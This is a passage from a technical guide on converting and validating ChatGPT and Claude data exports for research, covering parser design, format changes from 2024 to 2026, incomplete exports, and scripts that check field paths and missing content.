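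 "message_id": "A1", "block": 0,
 "parent_recorded": true, "parent_id": "U1", "list_position": null,
 "on_active_path": true, "hidden": false,
 "author": "model", "kind": "text",
 "time": "2026-02-03T09:15:04.500Z", "model": "gpt-5",
 "text": "Often two years.",
 "original": {...}}
```

Claude's answer has the same fields:

```
{"provider": "claude", "conversation_id": "c-2",
 "message_id": "m-2", "block": 1,
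 "parent_recorded": false, "parent_id": null, "list_position": 1,
 "on_active_path": null, "hidden": null,
 "author": "model", "kind": "text",
 "time": "2026-02-03T09:20:06Z", "model": null,
 "text": "Two years or more.",
 "original": {...}}
```

The two exchanges produce five records. Each question has one, ChatGPT's answer has one, and Claude's message has two because its reasoning gets a separate record, with `block` set to 0 and `kind` set to `reasoning`. ChatGPT's root produces no record.

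A null in these records means that the source doesn't supply the information. Claude's `model` is null because the export has no known model field, and its `hidden` is null because no one has reported a marker for hidden messages. A value of `false` would mean that the export had marked the message as visible. The Claude conversation's title is an empty string rather than null because the file contains an empty title, which the converter should copy unchanged.

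Removing the root leaves the user's first ChatGPT message without a parent, so its `parent_id` is null, like that of every Claude message. The `parent_recorded` field distinguishes the two cases. It is true for the ChatGPT message, which is the first in its conversation, and false for Claude messages, whose order comes from `list_position`.

Nulls also need care during analysis. By default, the Python library pandas leaves out rows with a missing key when it groups a table, so a researcher who calculates agreement rates by model would get results for ChatGPT models but none for Claude.

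The `original` field would contain the whole ChatGPT node or Claude message. It is better to store one original per message in a second table, because Claude's reasoning and answer come from the same object. The converter also has to save the conversation object without its messages, because fields such as `current_node` belong to the conversation. If OpenAI adds a field, the researcher can then look it up in the originals without asking volunteers for another export.

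Portable AI Memory has fields for the converter's version and for a SHA-256 checksum of the source file (a string that changes if anyone alters the file). With both, another researcher can tell whether two tables came from the same export and whether the same code produced them. Gines also tells developers to keep the old converter when a format changes, to read older exports.

### pond's rules against inventing and dropping data

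pond turns the preference for null into a rule. A parser may not fill a gap in the source with a default or a placeholder, because "a synthesized value is indistinguishable, downstream, from a real one". The program enforces this when it compiles. Values that might be missing have a special type, which only pond's own functions for reading the source can create. A developer who types in a made-up value gets an error. This rule is why pond leaves the link between a Claude search and its result empty instead of guessing it.

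A companion rule requires a field to become optional as soon as one source can't supply it. Version 0.2.7 of the specification requires every tool result to identify its call. Version 0.3.2 of the code, which includes the pond parser for Claude exports, leaves that identifier empty, so pond had to allow it to be missing. Portable AI Memory requires a time on each message, which would break this rule.

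The rule has exceptions. If a Claude message has no identifier, pond makes one from the conversation's identifier and the message's position. This is harmless, since the identifier isn't a fact about the conversation. Pond also marks a tool result as successful when the result doesn't record whether the tool failed. This is riskier, because someone studying how Claude reacts to failed searches couldn't use that field to tell a missing value from a recorded success.

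pond also forbids silent omissions. A parser has to store every field of each record it reads, in a field of its own or in a general one called `options`. That is why pond copies unknown types of Claude block into the conversation as text, which protects the contents of any type that Anthropic introduces later. However, pond labels these blocks "conversational", the same label it gives to a user's question, so a researcher can't use the label to filter them out. Giving such blocks the type "unknown" would preserve them just as well and make them easy to exclude.

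Pond's specification originally rejected storing a raw copy because the converted version was supposed to be complete on its own, but pond's Claude parser keeps one. When the parser restores a conversation to Anthropic's format, it uses the raw copy if it has one. Otherwise it rebuilds the conversation from pond's own fields, which leaves out the title, the summary and the details of attachments. Pond's experience is a strong argument for keeping the original, because the project first planned to do without it.

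Even pond's raw copy isn't always complete, because its database can't hold text above a certain size. pond cuts very long values and records their original size in bytes.

### The case for readable text

Nexus and chatgpt_to_markdown both produce Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings, links and emphasis. It opens in any text editor and probably still will in twenty years, so it is a sensible choice for someone who wants to reread their chats.

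Readable text is also useful in research. Few people can judge flattery while reading nested JSON, so people who label conversations by hand need a readable version. Volunteers need one even more, because they can't meaningfully consent to sharing a file they can't read.

Readable output can still show what is missing. Superkikim writes that Nexus marks missing attachments, and that its reports list what it left out and why. If someone selects the parts of a large ChatGPT export one by one, Nexus warns when a part is missing. These warnings are more useful to most people than pond's faithful copy of an unknown block.

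A Markdown note may show who wrote each message, but a program that uses the note as data has to recover that information from the formatting. Updating the notes can also cause errors, such as overwriting the user's own edits. To avoid this, Nexus adds only the new messages when a user imports a newer export.

Suppose someone imports the novel-writing chat when it ends with ChatGPT's advice about their own job. They later edit the question to be about their brother and import a new export. If Nexus keeps the old messages and adds the new ones below, the note would read as one conversation about both jobs. Nexus's main page has no description of how it handles this case. Nexus can rebuild notes from scratch, which should fix the order but deletes the user's edits to the note text.

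Keeping a full copy of an export is a privacy risk because it retains names, health problems and anything else people told the chatbot. pond's plans include removing sensitive details when a user copies or exports data, but "never at ingest", when pond first reads the file. By contrast, chatgpt_to_markdown removes the user's email address, phone number and year of birth by default, according to *ChatGPT Export Format*.

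A researcher who removes a volunteer's name from the `text` field also has to remove it from `original`, or restrict access to the originals more tightly. If the study's ethics approval forbids keeping the originals, the researcher should at least save a list of the fields the converter dropped.

For most studies, it is best to store structured records and generate readable text from them. If the text omits something, such as Claude's searches, the researcher can generate a new version that includes it. Reconstructing the records from the text is much harder.

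### How an emoji can move a citation

A tool that keeps citations can still put them in the wrong place. Martian Software's *ChatKeeper 1.3.0* (2025), the notes for a 22 October release, describes a fault that showed users strange codes instead of links to sources. The developer traced it to a difference in how Python and Java count characters in text.

Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all writing systems, gives each character a number called a code point. Python measures the length of a string in code points, while Java measures it in 16-bit units, which can hold numbers up to 65,535. Characters with higher numbers, including most emoji, need two units. The party popper 🎉 is number 127,881, so its length is one in Python and two in Java.

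Suppose ChatGPT writes this answer, with `[1]` standing for the marker that a parser should replace with a link:

```
Great idea 🎉 Two years.[1]
```

Counting from 0 as Python does, the marker starts at position 23 and ends just before position 26. If the export gives those two positions, Python and Java will cut out different text:

| Language | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `text[23:26]` | `[1]` |
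| Java | `text.substring(23, 26)` | `.[1` |

The Java program would remove the full stop, insert the link and leave a stray bracket after it. Each additional emoji before the citation would move the cut one character earlier. With three emoji, the program would remove "rs." from the end of "years." and leave the whole marker in the text, which resembles what ChatKeeper's users saw. The release notes show one of the stray codes, including `turn0search14`, but not the surrounding answer or the direction of the shift. This reconstruction therefore depends on the assumption that positions in the export are measured in code points.

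Java has a function that converts the positions:

```
int start = text.offsetByCodePoints(0, 23);
int end = text.offsetByCodePoints(0, 26);
text.substring(start, end);   // "[1]"
```

JavaScript counts text in the same way as Java, so parsers that run in a browser can have the same fault. It is easy to miss in testing because English letters, accented letters and most Chinese characters each need only one unit. A thumbs-up emoji with a skin tone moves the citation by two, because it consists of two code points that each need two units. A converter's tests should include an answer with several emoji before a citation. The converter should also check that the text it cuts out looks like a citation marker before replacing it.

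The fault doesn't affect a count of sources, but it matters if a researcher wants to know which claim a source supports. Portable AI Memory can't have this fault because it stores only a citation's title, address and an excerpt from the source, with no position in the answer. Without the position, it also can't show whether a source belongs to the claim about two years or to a different sentence.

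To repair files for chats that had not changed since the last export, ChatKeeper's users had to run the new version with the `--force` option, which made it convert those chats again. This required the original export, so someone who had kept only the Markdown would have been left with the broken citations.

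## What has changed in the export files, and how users found out

OpenAI changed the format of ChatGPT exports at least four times between spring 2025 and the end of 2026, and users usually found out when a program stopped working. Dated observations of Claude's exports are much rarer. Anthropic may have changed its format less, but fewer people have been tracking it.

A new export can cause problems even when its format hasn't changed. Suppose a researcher converts a volunteer's ChatGPT export and finds a picture missing. OpenAI may have renamed the image file so that the parser no longer recognises it, which is a format change. But the picture may instead come from a new ChatGPT feature that the parser has never supported, or OpenAI may have left it out of the export. If the picture was left out, the volunteer has to request another export. In the other two cases, the researcher can improve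 the parser and convert the same file again.

### ChatKeeper's release notes as evidence

The best record of changes to ChatGPT's export is the release notes for ChatKeeper, a converter that Martian Software sells for $29.99. The notes have 18 entries from 29 September 2024 to 22 June 2026, and three mention a changed export format. Customers are likely to complain if their chats no longer convert, so a serious breakage should come to light quickly.

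The notes are mostly one person's account, and they rarely name the fields that changed. Their dates show when the developer released a fix, which can be weeks after the change. The developer released nothing between 22 October 2025 and 30 January 2026, so a harmless change in those months could easily have gone unrecorded.

The date at the top of a page can also be misleading. Martian Software's *ChatKeeper 1.2.2* (2025) is dated 19 May 2025, but it opens with a warning from June 2026 that OpenAI recently changed the format. A reader who relies on the page's date could place that change more than a year too early.

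### Format changes in ChatGPT exports

| When | What changed | Who reported it | What broke | Confirmed by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2024 | something in the conversation file | ChatKeeper's developer | older forum scripts | not known |
| March or April 2025 | media folders, file names and image identifiers | a forum user | matching images to messages | not known |
| Mid-February 2026 | one conversation file became several | ChatKeeper's developer | programs that expected one file | partly, on help pages |
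| Late May 2026 | structure of the messages | ChatKeeper's developer | citations and, for some chats, the whole conversion | not known |
| Unknown, probably after April 2026 | conversation file moved to `personal/conversations/` | Epoch AI | nothing reported | not known |
| By early October 2026 | large archives came in several ZIP files | Superkikim | complete import of large exports | not known |
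| Between September and December 2026 | new browser viewer, `index.html` | OpenAI | nothing reported | yes |

The only source for the first row is one post in *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html*. ChatKeeper's developer, who had not yet released the program, warned that the format had "recently changed" and that the thread's example code was out of date, but didn't say in the post what had changed.

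The spring 2025 change is much better documented, because *ChatGPT Export Data organization has changed ... again, with no documentation*, a user's complaint, compares two archives. The one from early March had many folders containing audio recordings as `.wav` files. In the later one, those folders were gone and the recordings were `.dat` files in the main folder. Pictures from ChatGPT's new image generator were also `.dat` files, while older DALL-E images still had their own folder.

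The extension `.dat` gives almost no information about a file. The user worked out the types by opening files in a text editor and looking for `RIFF`, which marks a format used for audio, or `PNG`. Renaming one of the PNG files to end in `.png` made the picture visible.

The new names also broke the user's method of matching pictures to messages. Older names started with `file-`, an identifier and another hyphen, so a parser could take the first two pieces between hyphens. Here is what that rule does to three names, two of them from *ChatGPT Export Format* and one from the forum post:

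| File name | Result of the old rule |
|---|---|
| `file-1tisCpYYvMfEMvXcf5uNTb-python_guidelines.md` | `file-1tisCpYYvMfEMvXcf5uNTb` |
| `file_000000006d18720cb0249e36a7f3d2d5-Untitled 1.md` | the whole name |
| `file_00000000f6605230a72c9fe4513d8ec2.dat` | the whole name |

Only the first result is a usable identifier. The other two include the ending of the file name, so a parser that searches for them in the conversation file will find nothing. The parser then has both the picture and the message but can't connect them, and a user could easily think the export is incomplete.

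### The split into numbered files

In February 2026, the export changed just as ChatKeeper's developer was about to announce the program's first desktop version. Conversations were now split across files named `conversations-000.json`, `conversations-001.json` and so on. Martian Software's *ChatKeeper 2026.02.048-adventure (Adventure Build)* (2026), released on 26 February, added support for these files. The developer called this "not a huge change", though it took several code updates and a lot of testing. In the *Decoding Exported Data* thread, the developer later dated the export change to mid-February and suggested that it might be why other people's scripts had stopped working.

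A script that looks for `conversations.json` by its exact name will usually fail with an error, which alerts the researcher to the problem. It is worse if a volunteer uploads only the first numbered file, because the researcher then gets a valid file with complete conversations and no sign that other files exist.

OpenAI has confirmed the numbered files but has not announced them as a change. Its page on moving chats between accounts and its page for Edu workspaces both mention numbered files for "larger exports", but neither gives a date for the change or a size threshold, so smaller exports may still have a single file. Martian Software's *ChatKeeper 2026.03.001* (2026) supports both forms. Any study will need to do the same, since two volunteers could send different forms on the same day.

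Portable AI Memory's description from February 2026 lists only `conversations.json`. The export it describes may have been small, or someone may have requested it before mid-February.

### The restructured messages of May 2026

The late May change affected the messages themselves. On 4 June, Martian Software released a quick fix to ChatKeeper for the many warnings and the error caused by a null field, but citations still had problems. By 22 June, the developer had restored support for Canvas documents, search results, generated images, citations, research status and memory updates.

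That list is good evidence of a format change. ChatKeeper had already handled these features, so new features in ChatGPT can't explain why it stopped. The 14 May release dealt only with problems that some chat titles caused on unusual computer setups, which fits the developer's estimate that the restructuring came later that month.

ChatKeeper produced badly formed Markdown for some conversations and stopped completely on others. A researcher who tested a new export with two or three simple chats might therefore have missed the problems.

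### Dating the new folder

Epoch AI's upload page is undated, so it's hard to tell when `personal/conversations/conversations.json` became the "current" location. The page mentions files numbered from `conversations-000.json`, so its present wording must be later than mid-February 2026 if ChatKeeper's developer dated the split correctly. Another clue is that it mentions billing files, which aren't in the list of contents in *ChatGPT Export Format* from April 2026.

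The download's name may narrow the date further. Epoch AI and Superkikim both call it `OpenAI-export.zip`, the latter in the notes for the Nexus version released around the start of October. In *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats*, the archive of 2 September has a long name beginning with `chatgpt_export_dump`. If OpenAI changed the name and the folders together, it probably did so in September 2026. But the forum user may have renamed the file, and OpenAI may use different names for small and large exports. The change can be dated with reasonable confidence only to after mid-February 2026.

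The Nexus notes also show that a large `OpenAI-export.zip` can be split into further ZIP files inside it, with names beginning `part-`. A program may have to handle these as well as the numbered files that split the list of conversations.

The new viewer is easier to date. The forum user's archive of 2 September still had `chat.html`, and OpenAI was describing `index.html` by 2 December. OpenAI could have changed the viewer for some accounts first, so other exports from those three months may contain either file.

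### The exports that lost images and replies

Less than a month after the restructuring, ChatKeeper's developer, Martian Software, found a more serious problem. New exports lacked reasoning, generated images and the replies to image requests. Such a loss is easy to miss. On 22 June, the company listed no known issues and said that generated images worked again, and it warned about the missing data only three days later.

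The developer must have tested the images on files that still contained them. Either OpenAI's export changed around 22 June or the developer was using slightly older exports.

By 12 July, the developer had found the problem in their own exports and in at least one other user's. They had an open case with OpenAI, had exchanged several emails with the company over about two weeks, and were asking customers how their July exports had turned out. The developer hasn't published OpenAI's replies, and there is no known public explanation.

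The developer thought the change was a bug. This is very plausible for the images, because OpenAI promised "your chat history and other relevant account data" on its export page, and a reply to a request for a picture is clearly chat history. The missing reasoning is less clearly a bug, because a company might deliberately withhold it while still exporting the answers. The July update mentions only images and the related replies, so it doesn't show whether reasoning was still missing.

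The export from 2 September doesn't settle this either. Its owner wrote that it contained images, but the owner could have uploaded them. Their script skips two types of reasoning message, which might mean the file contained them. But ChatGPT helped write the script and could have taken the types from older exports.

ChatKeeper began to warn users about incomplete exports in the autumn. Martian Software's *ChatKeeper Adventure Builds* lists a test version from 27 September that detects signs of missing data and lets the user continue. On the same day, the developer added a notice about the missing data to *ChatKeeper 2026.05.004-adventure (Adventure Build)* (2026), an older release. The full release on 11 October also warned users before they resynced every conversation from a suspect file. ChatKeeper updates its text files to match the newest export, so a resync could presumably replace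 a complete chat with an incomplete one.

The developer advised users to keep older exports. This protects chats exported before June, but not a picture ChatGPT made in July. For a study of flattery, the missing replies would matter more than the missing pictures. If a user asked for a cover for their novel, and ChatGPT drew one and called the novel a future bestseller, the export might contain the request but not the praise.

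Two accounts are enough to show that the problem was real, and the autumn warnings suggest that it continued. This is too little evidence to estimate how many people were affected or what share of exports had gaps.

### Earlier incomplete exports

Users had reported missing conversations long before June 2026. In *Incomplete data export with conversations.json*, a user reported that their newest export contained nothing from before 28 October 2024, and that the ZIP file had shrunk from more than 35 MB to 4 MB. The user had an older export for comparison, but a researcher with only the new one could easily have assumed that this person started using ChatGPT on 28 October.

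*ChatGPT Export not exporting latest conversations*, a thread from around autumn 2024, describes the opposite problem, in which exports lacked recent chats. Participants said the problem later cleared up. An incomplete export can therefore be missing either its oldest or its newest chats, and checking only the newest message will not detect missing older ones.

Some participants suspected that their histories were too large. One had trouble when the conversation file exceeded about 17 MB or the ZIP exceeded about 7 MB. Another then received a 32.5 MB ZIP, so 7 MB can't have been a fixed limit for everyone. Size may still have mattered, since one user's exports started working after they deleted old chats.

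Generated images have also been present in some exports and missing from others. In *Data Export does NOT export images and other files anymore?*, a user's first export had no generated images, a second one had them, and a later one didn't. The post is undated, but it mentions the popularity of GPT-4o's image generation, so it probably dates from spring 2025 or later. This looks more like an unreliable export process than a format change, which should not reverse between two requests from the same account. One complete export therefore doesn't guarantee that the next will be complete.

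### Exports that never arrived, or arrived broken

Some users got no export. In *ChatGPT Export Data to Email Not Working*, one person wrote that their exports had stopped on 15 September 2024, after about 90 successful ones. In March 2025, they created a new account and received its exports five times in a row, while the old account still didn't work. Support had told them to check their spam folder, but this result suggests that spam filtering probably wasn't the cause.

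The same thread has the clearest case of OpenAI confirming an export fault. ChatKeeper's developer reported a delivery problem through the support bot. OpenAI acknowledged the problem, then told the developer when work on it had started and when it was fixed. Other users in the thread described automated replies and closed tickets. OpenAI does sometimes confirm faults, but it may do so only in private correspondence.

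In *ChatGPT data export ZIP downloads are incomplete/corrupted and cannot be extracted*, a user downloaded the same export three times on 9 June 2026 and couldn't open any of the files. The files ranged from about 1.96 GB to 2.49 GB, and the user's unzip program couldn't find the directory that a ZIP file keeps at its end. This problem could easily be confused with the losses ChatKeeper's developer found that month.

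Different sizes for the same export suggest that the downloads stopped at different points. If so, the original archive may have been complete. Someone signing as "Smith", presumably an OpenAI employee, replied without identifying a cause and asked the user to open a support ticket and provide a log of the failed download.

A user in the forum topic *ChatGPT Data Exports Broken (Again)* reported that exports had stopped arriving after OpenAI introduced group chats. The forum closed the topic after 24 hours and the page shows no replies, so there is no evidence there to establish whether group chats had anything to do with the problem.

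### New features that look like format changes

ChatGPT's export also changes as OpenAI adds new products. ChatKeeper added preliminary support for Canvas and search on 24 November 2024, support for reasoning on 19 May 2025, and basic logging of OpenAI's Apps on 22 October 2025. Its March 2026 release handled "Your Year with ChatGPT" conversations. An older parser could fail on any of these even if OpenAI had not changed any existing fields.

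These dates show only when ChatKeeper could read a feature, which may have entered the export months earlier. ChatKeeper's developer also found faults in how OpenAI exported Canvas chats, reported them and added workarounds, so the first Canvas files are not a reliable guide to the intended format.

A new feature and a format change can also appear at the same time. In spring 2025, images from the new generator had new identifiers, while DALL-E images still had the old ones. An old chat can help distinguish the two, because a new feature is unlikely to explain why an untouched conversation from 2023 looks different in a new export.

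### Where the descriptions disagree

*ChatGPT Export Format* calls names with `file-` "modern" and those with `file_` "legacy". The forum user said the opposite in spring 2025. The dated evidence favours the forum user, because the broken archive of June 2026 contained a file called `file_000000007438872069d7a41a8730476b3.dat`, more than a year after the forum user called the underscore form new.

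The forum user was also partly wrong, because the `file_` form was new for images but not for the export as a whole. Their own example of an audio file from early March 2025 already had an identifier beginning with `file_`. One archive can contain both forms, presumably because a file keeps the identifier it received when someone uploaded or generated it.

The wrong label does no harm in the converter behind *ChatGPT Export Format* because the converter reads both forms. But it could lead another developer to skip "legacy" files and lose the newest pictures.

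Descriptions of the split conversation files differ on where the numbering starts. The import guide for MemoryPlugin, a service that imports chats from several chatbots, gives yet another description.

| Source | First numbered file |
|---|---|
| Martian Software | `conversations-000.json` |
| Epoch AI | `conversations-000.json` |
| *ChatGPT Export Format* | `conversations-0.json` in examples, three digits elsewhere |
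| MemoryPlugin | `conversations-001.json` |
| OpenAI | no number given |

Three-digit numbering starting from 000 is the best supported version, because ChatKeeper's developer had to make the program work with real exports and Epoch AI gives the same file names. The other guides may differ because OpenAI used more than one naming scheme, but simple mistakes are just as likely.

A person who selects every file by hand won't notice the difference, but a program that starts counting at 001 will skip the first file if the numbering starts at 000, and it may not report an error. The script from September 2026 avoids this by accepting `conversations.json` with or without a hyphen and any number of digits.

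### The thinner record for Claude

Even the start of Claude's export is hard to date. In an undated post in *Plugin*, the Obsidian forum thread about the Nexus plug-in, Superkikim wrote that Claude had introduced data export "some days ago". The post came before version 1.0.2 of Nexus.

The rest of the chronology consists mainly of the earliest dates by which someone had seen a feature:

| Feature of the Claude export | Earliest dated evidence | Basis |
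|---|---|---|
| `content` list beside `text` | January 2025 | date inside Basic Memory's invented sample |
| `thinking` and tool blocks | February 2026 | Portable AI Memory's real export |
| `projects.json` and `memories.json` | February 2026 | Portable AI Memory's real export |
| `messages` in place of `chat_messages` | April 2026 | mvalentsev's second-hand report |
| No contents of uploaded files | June 2026 | comments by pond's author |

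None of these dates is when a change first appeared in the exports, and the one from an invented sample is the least reliable guide to that. The `memories.json` file could have been in Claude exports for a week or a year before Portable AI Memory described it.

The two best descriptions of Anthropic's conversation file from 2026 are very similar. Portable AI Memory's from February and pond's from June both list `chat_messages`, `sender` and typed content blocks. This is some evidence that Anthropic didn't rebuild the file that spring, when OpenAI was rebuilding its own. But the descriptions are based on exports from different accounts, and neither would show a change that lasted only from March to May.

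The voice recordings that Anthropic added to its help page in November 2026 may be a later change, or only new wording.

Fewer people have also been checking Claude's file for changes. ChatKeeper reads only ChatGPT exports. Nexus began with ChatGPT too, and in the version 1.0.7 notes in *Plugin*, Superkikim described Claude support as "coming next". Developers who do read Claude exports often use only part of them. The importer described in *Import Provider Exports* reads Claude's conversations and messages but doesn't yet fully handle projects, memories or users. If Anthropic renamed a field in `memories.json`, that importer would probably keep working, and its developer would have no reason to look for the change.

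The sparse record is therefore weak evidence that Claude's format is stable. The edit histories of Claude parsers could add dates to it, since `thinking` blocks, for example, usually existed by the time a developer added a rule for them. Two dated exports of the same old chats would be better, because they would show what Anthropic changed even if no program broke.

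## How to detect a format change or an incomplete export

A parser can run without errors on an export that has lost many of its replies, so a research team is better off running a fixed set of checks on every file before analysing any messages. Comparing the file's field names with those of known versions will catch most format changes. Finding lost content requires other checks, the best of which uses two exports from the same account.

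### Checking the archive

The command `unzip -t` tests every file in an archive for damage without extracting anything. In *ChatGPT data export ZIP downloads are incomplete/corrupted and cannot be extracted*, all three downloads failed this test. Volunteers or an upload page should run it while the download link still works.

Some ChatGPT exports include `export_manifest.json`, a file list described in *ChatGPT Export Format*. A script can compare the paths and sizes in this list with the files in the archive. If a listed file is missing or has the wrong size, something probably went wrong after OpenAI built the archive. chatgpt-to-markdown's *Troubleshooting* gives three common causes of missing files: the browser left out attachments, the user extracted only part of the ZIP, or someone deleted a file by hand.

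The manifest is much weaker evidence about what OpenAI itself left out. The same export process presumably writes both the archive and the manifest, so a picture it left out of the archive probably won't be in the manifest either. The manifest may also be absent, and no one seems to have described one in a Claude export.

### Listing the field paths

A field path is the route to a value through the nested data. For example, `$[].chat_messages[].sender` means the sender of each message in each conversation. This function goes through a conversation file and produces every path with the type of its value:

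```
from collections import Counter

KINDS = {dict: "object", list: "list", str: "text", bool: "boolean",
         int: "number", float: "number", type(None): "null"}

def field_paths(value, path="$"):
    yield path, KINDS[type(value)]
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        for key, item in value.items():
            step = "*" if path.endswith(".mapping") else key
            yield from field_paths(item, path + "." + step)
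    elif isinstance(value, list):
        for item in value:
            yield from field_paths(item, path + "[]")

counts = Counter(field_paths(conversations))
```

The result contains no message text, so researchers can keep it even if they have to delete the export. The asterisk matters because ChatGPT's `mapping` uses node identifiers as field names. Without it, the list would grow with every message, and two files in the same format would seem to have almost nothing in common. Claude's tool calls need similar care because the fields inside `input` depend on the tool, so a new tool can add paths even if the rest of the format stays the same.

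In an invented example, the old version of a file has 40 paths. The new one keeps 36 of them, drops 4 and adds 8, so the two versions have 48 different paths between them. Their overlap is 36/48, or 0.75. (Statisticians call this the Jaccard index.)

*Volatility of data download packages* (Carrière, Boeschoten and de Schipper, 2023) measures change differently, dividing the number of deleted and relocated items by the number of items in the first file. It ignores new items because they don't break an extraction script. In the example, with no relocated fields, this gives 4/40, or 0.1. This is closer to what a parser's developer wants to know, but the eight new paths are still worth checking because they may contain the content of the four missing ones.

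Neither number should decide whether a file is safe to use. A new version that lost only `current_node` would have an overlap of 39/40, or 0.975, yet a parser could no longer find the active path through the conversation. An export from someone who has never uploaded a file or used voice might contain only 25 of the 40 known paths. Its overlap would be 0.625, even though the format hadn't changed.

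It is therefore better to compare each file with all the paths the team has seen in a known version. An unknown path is worth investigating even if only one volunteer has it. A path missing from one small export means little unless the next thirty exports lack it too.

### Borrowing from schema inference

Schema inference is the task of working out a schema from examples. *Schema Extraction on Semi-structured Data*, a 2020 survey of tools for this, describes MongoDB-schema, which reports how many records contain each field and the probability that a record contains it. These figures are more useful than a list of paths because they can reveal a change even when a field's path still exists. For example, if `model_slug` appears in 95 per cent of answers in older files and 20 per cent in a new one, something has probably changed.

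MongoDB-schema takes a random sample of 100 records, which is too few for chat exports. A field that occurs in one conversation in a hundred has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from such a sample (0.99 to the power of 100). Rare fields are often the ones that break parsers, so the function above reads the whole file.

In both ChatGPT's messages and Claude's content blocks, the type determines which other fields appear. Programmers call this a tagged union, and *Extracting JSON Schemas with Tagged Unions* (2023) covers how to recover this structure from data. For exports, it is enough for the script to add the type to the path, as in `content[type=thinking].thinking`, and count each type separately. Otherwise, the `text` field that ChatGPT uses for code, search results and errors would appear as one path, and the loss of one type would be easy to miss.

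Path counts from several people are also easy to combine. *JSONoid* (2023) builds schema discovery on monoids, mathematical structures whose elements can be combined in any grouping with the same result. Path counts have this property, so each volunteer's computer can produce its own counts and the researcher can add them up without holding the export files.

But an inferred schema describes only the data it was inferred from, not the data that should have been there. If a volunteer asked ChatGPT for 200 pictures and the export lost 199 of the replies, the remaining reply would still produce every path that the full set did. The loss that Martian Software reported in June 2026 could pass this test in any account where a few examples of each message type survived.

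A value can also change its meaning while its path and type stay the same. If OpenAI began to write times in milliseconds, `create_time` would still be a number, but every chat would appear to date from tens of thousands of years in the future. Checking that dates fall between ChatGPT's launch and the day of the export request would catch this. Carrière and colleagues found a milder case in TikTok's file, where the web addresses changed during their study but the structure did not. Conversely, they found that deleting one Facebook post changed the structure slightly (a score of 0.006).

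### Checking for missing content

A team can run these checks on one export, without an older copy for comparison:

| Check | What to flag | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Links | a parent that isn't in the file | none likely |
| Identifiers | the same identifier on two conversations or messages | the volunteer selected one file twice |
| Dates | a long period without messages | a holiday, or deleted chats |
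| Replies | a user's message with no answer | the user stopped the answer |
| File pointers | a pointer with no matching file | incomplete extraction |
| Tools and reasoning | a sudden fall in the share of answers with either | the user changed models or habits |

Claude's file has no known parent links, so the nearest equivalent to a parent-link check is to count the tool calls and tool results in each message and flag any message where the numbers differ.

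If a comparison shows that two copies of a conversation are identical, one can be deleted. Copies that differ need checking first, because they may come from exports requested on different dates, and the older copy could contain a reply that the newer one lacks.

A gap in the dates is easy to find when there are chats on both sides of it. An export that starts too late, like the one described earlier that began on 28 October 2024, is harder to notice. Researchers can ask volunteers roughly when they began using the chatbot. ChatGPT's file of answer ratings can also help, because each rating has a date and a `conversation_id`. A rating from March that belongs to a conversation missing from the export is evidence that the conversation once existed. It doesn't prove that the export is faulty, since the user may have deleted the chat while OpenAI kept the rating.

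A few unanswered messages are normal because people press stop or lose their connection, so the rate over time matters more than the total. If an account with 1,000 questions a month had 10 unanswered in May and 60 in June, that would be a good reason to read some of the June chats. The script should look for answers on every branch and leave out custom instructions, which never get a reply.

The share of answers with reasoning is the hardest to interpret, because it can fall when people switch to a model that doesn't produce any. Grouping exports by request date partly solves this problem. Suppose 30 per cent of the answers written in March have reasoning in exports requested in May, but none do in exports requested in July. A change in people's habits is an unlikely explanation, because both figures cover answers written in the same month. The two groups contain different volunteers, however,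 so the test needs a reasonable number in each.

Researchers should run all of these checks on the original export. The converter chatgpt-to-markdown leaves out reasoning by default, so a researcher who looked for reasoning in the converted text would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had left it out. Researchers can't check file pointers after an upload through a tool like Epoch AI's, because it doesn't upload the files they refer to. Such a tool could count the unresolved pointers in the browser before the upload and send the total.

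### Comparing two exports of the same account

An older export of the same account is the best evidence of what a new one should contain. Some volunteers may already have one. The script matches conversations by identifier, then matches the messages within each conversation and compares the fields of each matched message.

| Older export | Newer export | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| conversation present | conversation absent | deletion by the user, or loss |
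| message present | conversation present, message absent | loss |
| reasoning or image present | message present, content absent | loss, or a move to another field |
| conversation absent | present, with an earlier start date | the older export was incomplete |

To find out whether a missing conversation was deleted or left out of the export, the team can give the volunteer its title and date and ask them to look for it on the website. If it's still there, the export left it out. If it isn't, the volunteer probably deleted it, though they may not remember doing so. An organisation's retention settings could also have removed it.

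Say a March export has 500 conversations, and a July export from the same account has 480 of them plus 90 new ones. The volunteer searches the account for the other 20 and finds 3. The July export should have contained 483 of the March conversations, so it is missing 3, or 0.6 per cent. Counting all 20 as missing would give 4 per cent.

When the volunteer can't explain the missing chats, the next best evidence is the pattern of what is missing. People tend to delete chats individually, so if everything before a certain day is missing, or every reply that contained an image, the export is the more likely cause.

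Exports from other kinds of service can omit old data by design. *Automatic de-identification of Data Download Packages* (2021) notes that companies keep some data, such as search histories, only for a limited time. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, found that Instagram's exports covered at most two weeks of watch history and TikTok's about six months, while YouTube's covered the account's whole lifetime. There is no report of a similar limit for personal ChatGPT or Claude accounts, but one could explain why many exports have the same cut-off.

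### Whether identifiers stay the same

The comparison works only if a conversation keeps the same identifier from one export to the next. No one seems to have published a direct test of this for either chatbot, but the indirect evidence is fairly good. In *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html*, ChatKeeper's developer describes a program that keeps text files in sync with newer ChatGPT exports, which would be hard if the identifiers changed between exports. pond uses each Claude conversation's `uuid` to check whether it has already imported the chat. If Anthropic assigned new `uuid`s in each export, pond's users would get another copy of their whole history with every import.

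In a few days, a team can test whether identifiers are stable by requesting two exports from one account and deleting nothing in between. Every conversation and message in the first export should have the same identifier in the second. If none match, the script can match conversations by start time and first message instead.

Identifiers generated by a parser are less dependable. When a Claude message has no identifier, pond substitutes one that depends on the message's position. If a later export omitted the second message, every message after it would move up one place and get the identifier previously assigned to the message before it.

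### Accounts with known contents

Researchers can use their own accounts so that they don't have to question volunteers about deleted chats. Karnam and colleagues ran automated accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, logged what the accounts did, and compared the logs with the exports over a month. They checked for completeness (everything is there), correctness (the details are accurate) and consistency (repeated requests give the same data). TikTok's exports met all three criteria, but Instagram's and YouTube's were missing varying amounts of data.

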